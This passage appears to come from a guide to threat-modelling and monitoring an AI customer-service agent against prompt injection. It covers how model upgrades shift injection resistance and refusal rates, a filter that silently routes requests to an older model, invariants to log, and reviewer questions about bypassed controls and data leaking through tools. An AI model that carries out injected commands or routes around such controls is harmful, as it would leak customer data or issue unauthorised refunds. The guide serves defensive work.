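A model upgrade can make an agent safer in one way and less safe in another. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. In tests of coding and computer use, however, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. Switching to a cheaper model can also have mixed effects. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use, but did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark.

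Model upgrades often require a new prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists differences from Opus 5 that may call for changes to the prompt or harness, including how the model handles unattended tasks and pasted text. The team should test the new model with the new prompt, since that is the combination customers will use.

The model can even change without an upgrade. In some of Anthropic's products, a safety filter can pass a request to an older model. During Gray Swan's tests of Fable 5.1, this happened in 23% of all runs and about half of the coding runs. The switch made no clear difference to resistance in those tests, but a team should log which model answered each call, or it may attribute a failure to the wrong model.

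A near miss is an event in which only luck or the last remaining control prevented a breach. The team should add it to the tests, then find out why the earlier controls didn't stop it. The team also needs to review the threat model on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a quarter, because changes outside the company, such as a courier redesigning its tracking page, may not trigger an internal review.

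### Logs that show an invariant under strain

Microsoft recommends logging prompts and context, recording what caused each action, and flagging outputs that untrusted data has influenced. An investigator will need all of this after a breach, but nobody can read it every day. The team can choose a few counts for each invariant and check those daily instead.

| Invariant | Signs of strain | Sign of a breach |
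|---|---|---|
| Customer data | The harness strips more links and images from replies | A message contains another customer's details |
| Refund limits | The rule refuses more refunds, or the daily count often nears 20 | Refunds on an order exceed its price |
| Stored instructions | The harness rejects more attempts to save free text | The memory contains an entry outside the fixed lists |
| Traceable refunds | More refund calls have a missing or used request number | A payment has no matching request |
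| Five automatic emails a day | More customers reach the limit | A customer receives a sixth |

Comparing records from different systems reveals signs of a breach. For example, a short program can match the payment company's refunds to the shop's request forms each night. Signs of strain are harder to interpret. Refunds may approach the daily limit because of an attack, a courier strike or a batch of faulty kettles, so someone has to read a sample of the cases.

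Zero refusals can also be a bad sign. If the refund rule has refused nothing for three months, customers may have behaved well, or a new release may have bypassed the rule. The team can find out by using a test account to send a weekly request that the rule must refuse.

Software can carry out some of the planned responses. Microsoft's examples include limiting how often a tool runs, revoking access and switching off a feature. If the shop finds a refund without a request, the harness can stop automatic refunds at once, and staff will process refunds by hand until someone finds the cause. If one customer's details reach another, the head of data protection has to decide what to tell them both, so the plan needs her phone number and a deputy's name.

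### Questions for a reviewer

Shostack's fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", is hard for a team to answer about its own work. TRACE relies on a senior reviewer to answer it, but even a small company can ask someone from another team to spend an afternoon on the questions below.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| How would anyone know that this invariant had broken? | Nobody can name a record that would show it |
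| Which edge is each control on, and which routes does it close? | The document lists "guardrails" or "human review" without an edge |
| Who owns each edge? | The team names a department that has never heard of the agent |
| When did someone last check each assumption, and how? | There is no date, or the only evidence is a supplier's brochure |
| What happens if the model does whatever an attacker wants? | The answer is a figure for how rarely attacks fool the model |
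| Which tests have failed? | None ever has |
| What has changed since the last review? | The live agent has a tool that isn't on the map |
| Who accepted each remaining risk? | Only the people who built the agent |

The question about controls and edges would have exposed the hiring company's leak. If an edge has no owner, nobody will be responsible for checking it after a change, such as a new calendar feature that might let notes leave through the calendar service.

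A reviewer should ask for evidence as well as answers. She can choose the most serious invariant and watch the team run its test, once with the control enabled and once with it disabled. She can also pick a few tool calls from yesterday's log and find each one on the map. If one crosses an edge that the map doesn't show, the threat model is out of date.

These questions won't reveal a loss that nobody has thought of. To find one, the reviewer could talk to someone who deals with the consequences, such as the person who answers the shop's phone, and ask what she would least like to explain to a customer.
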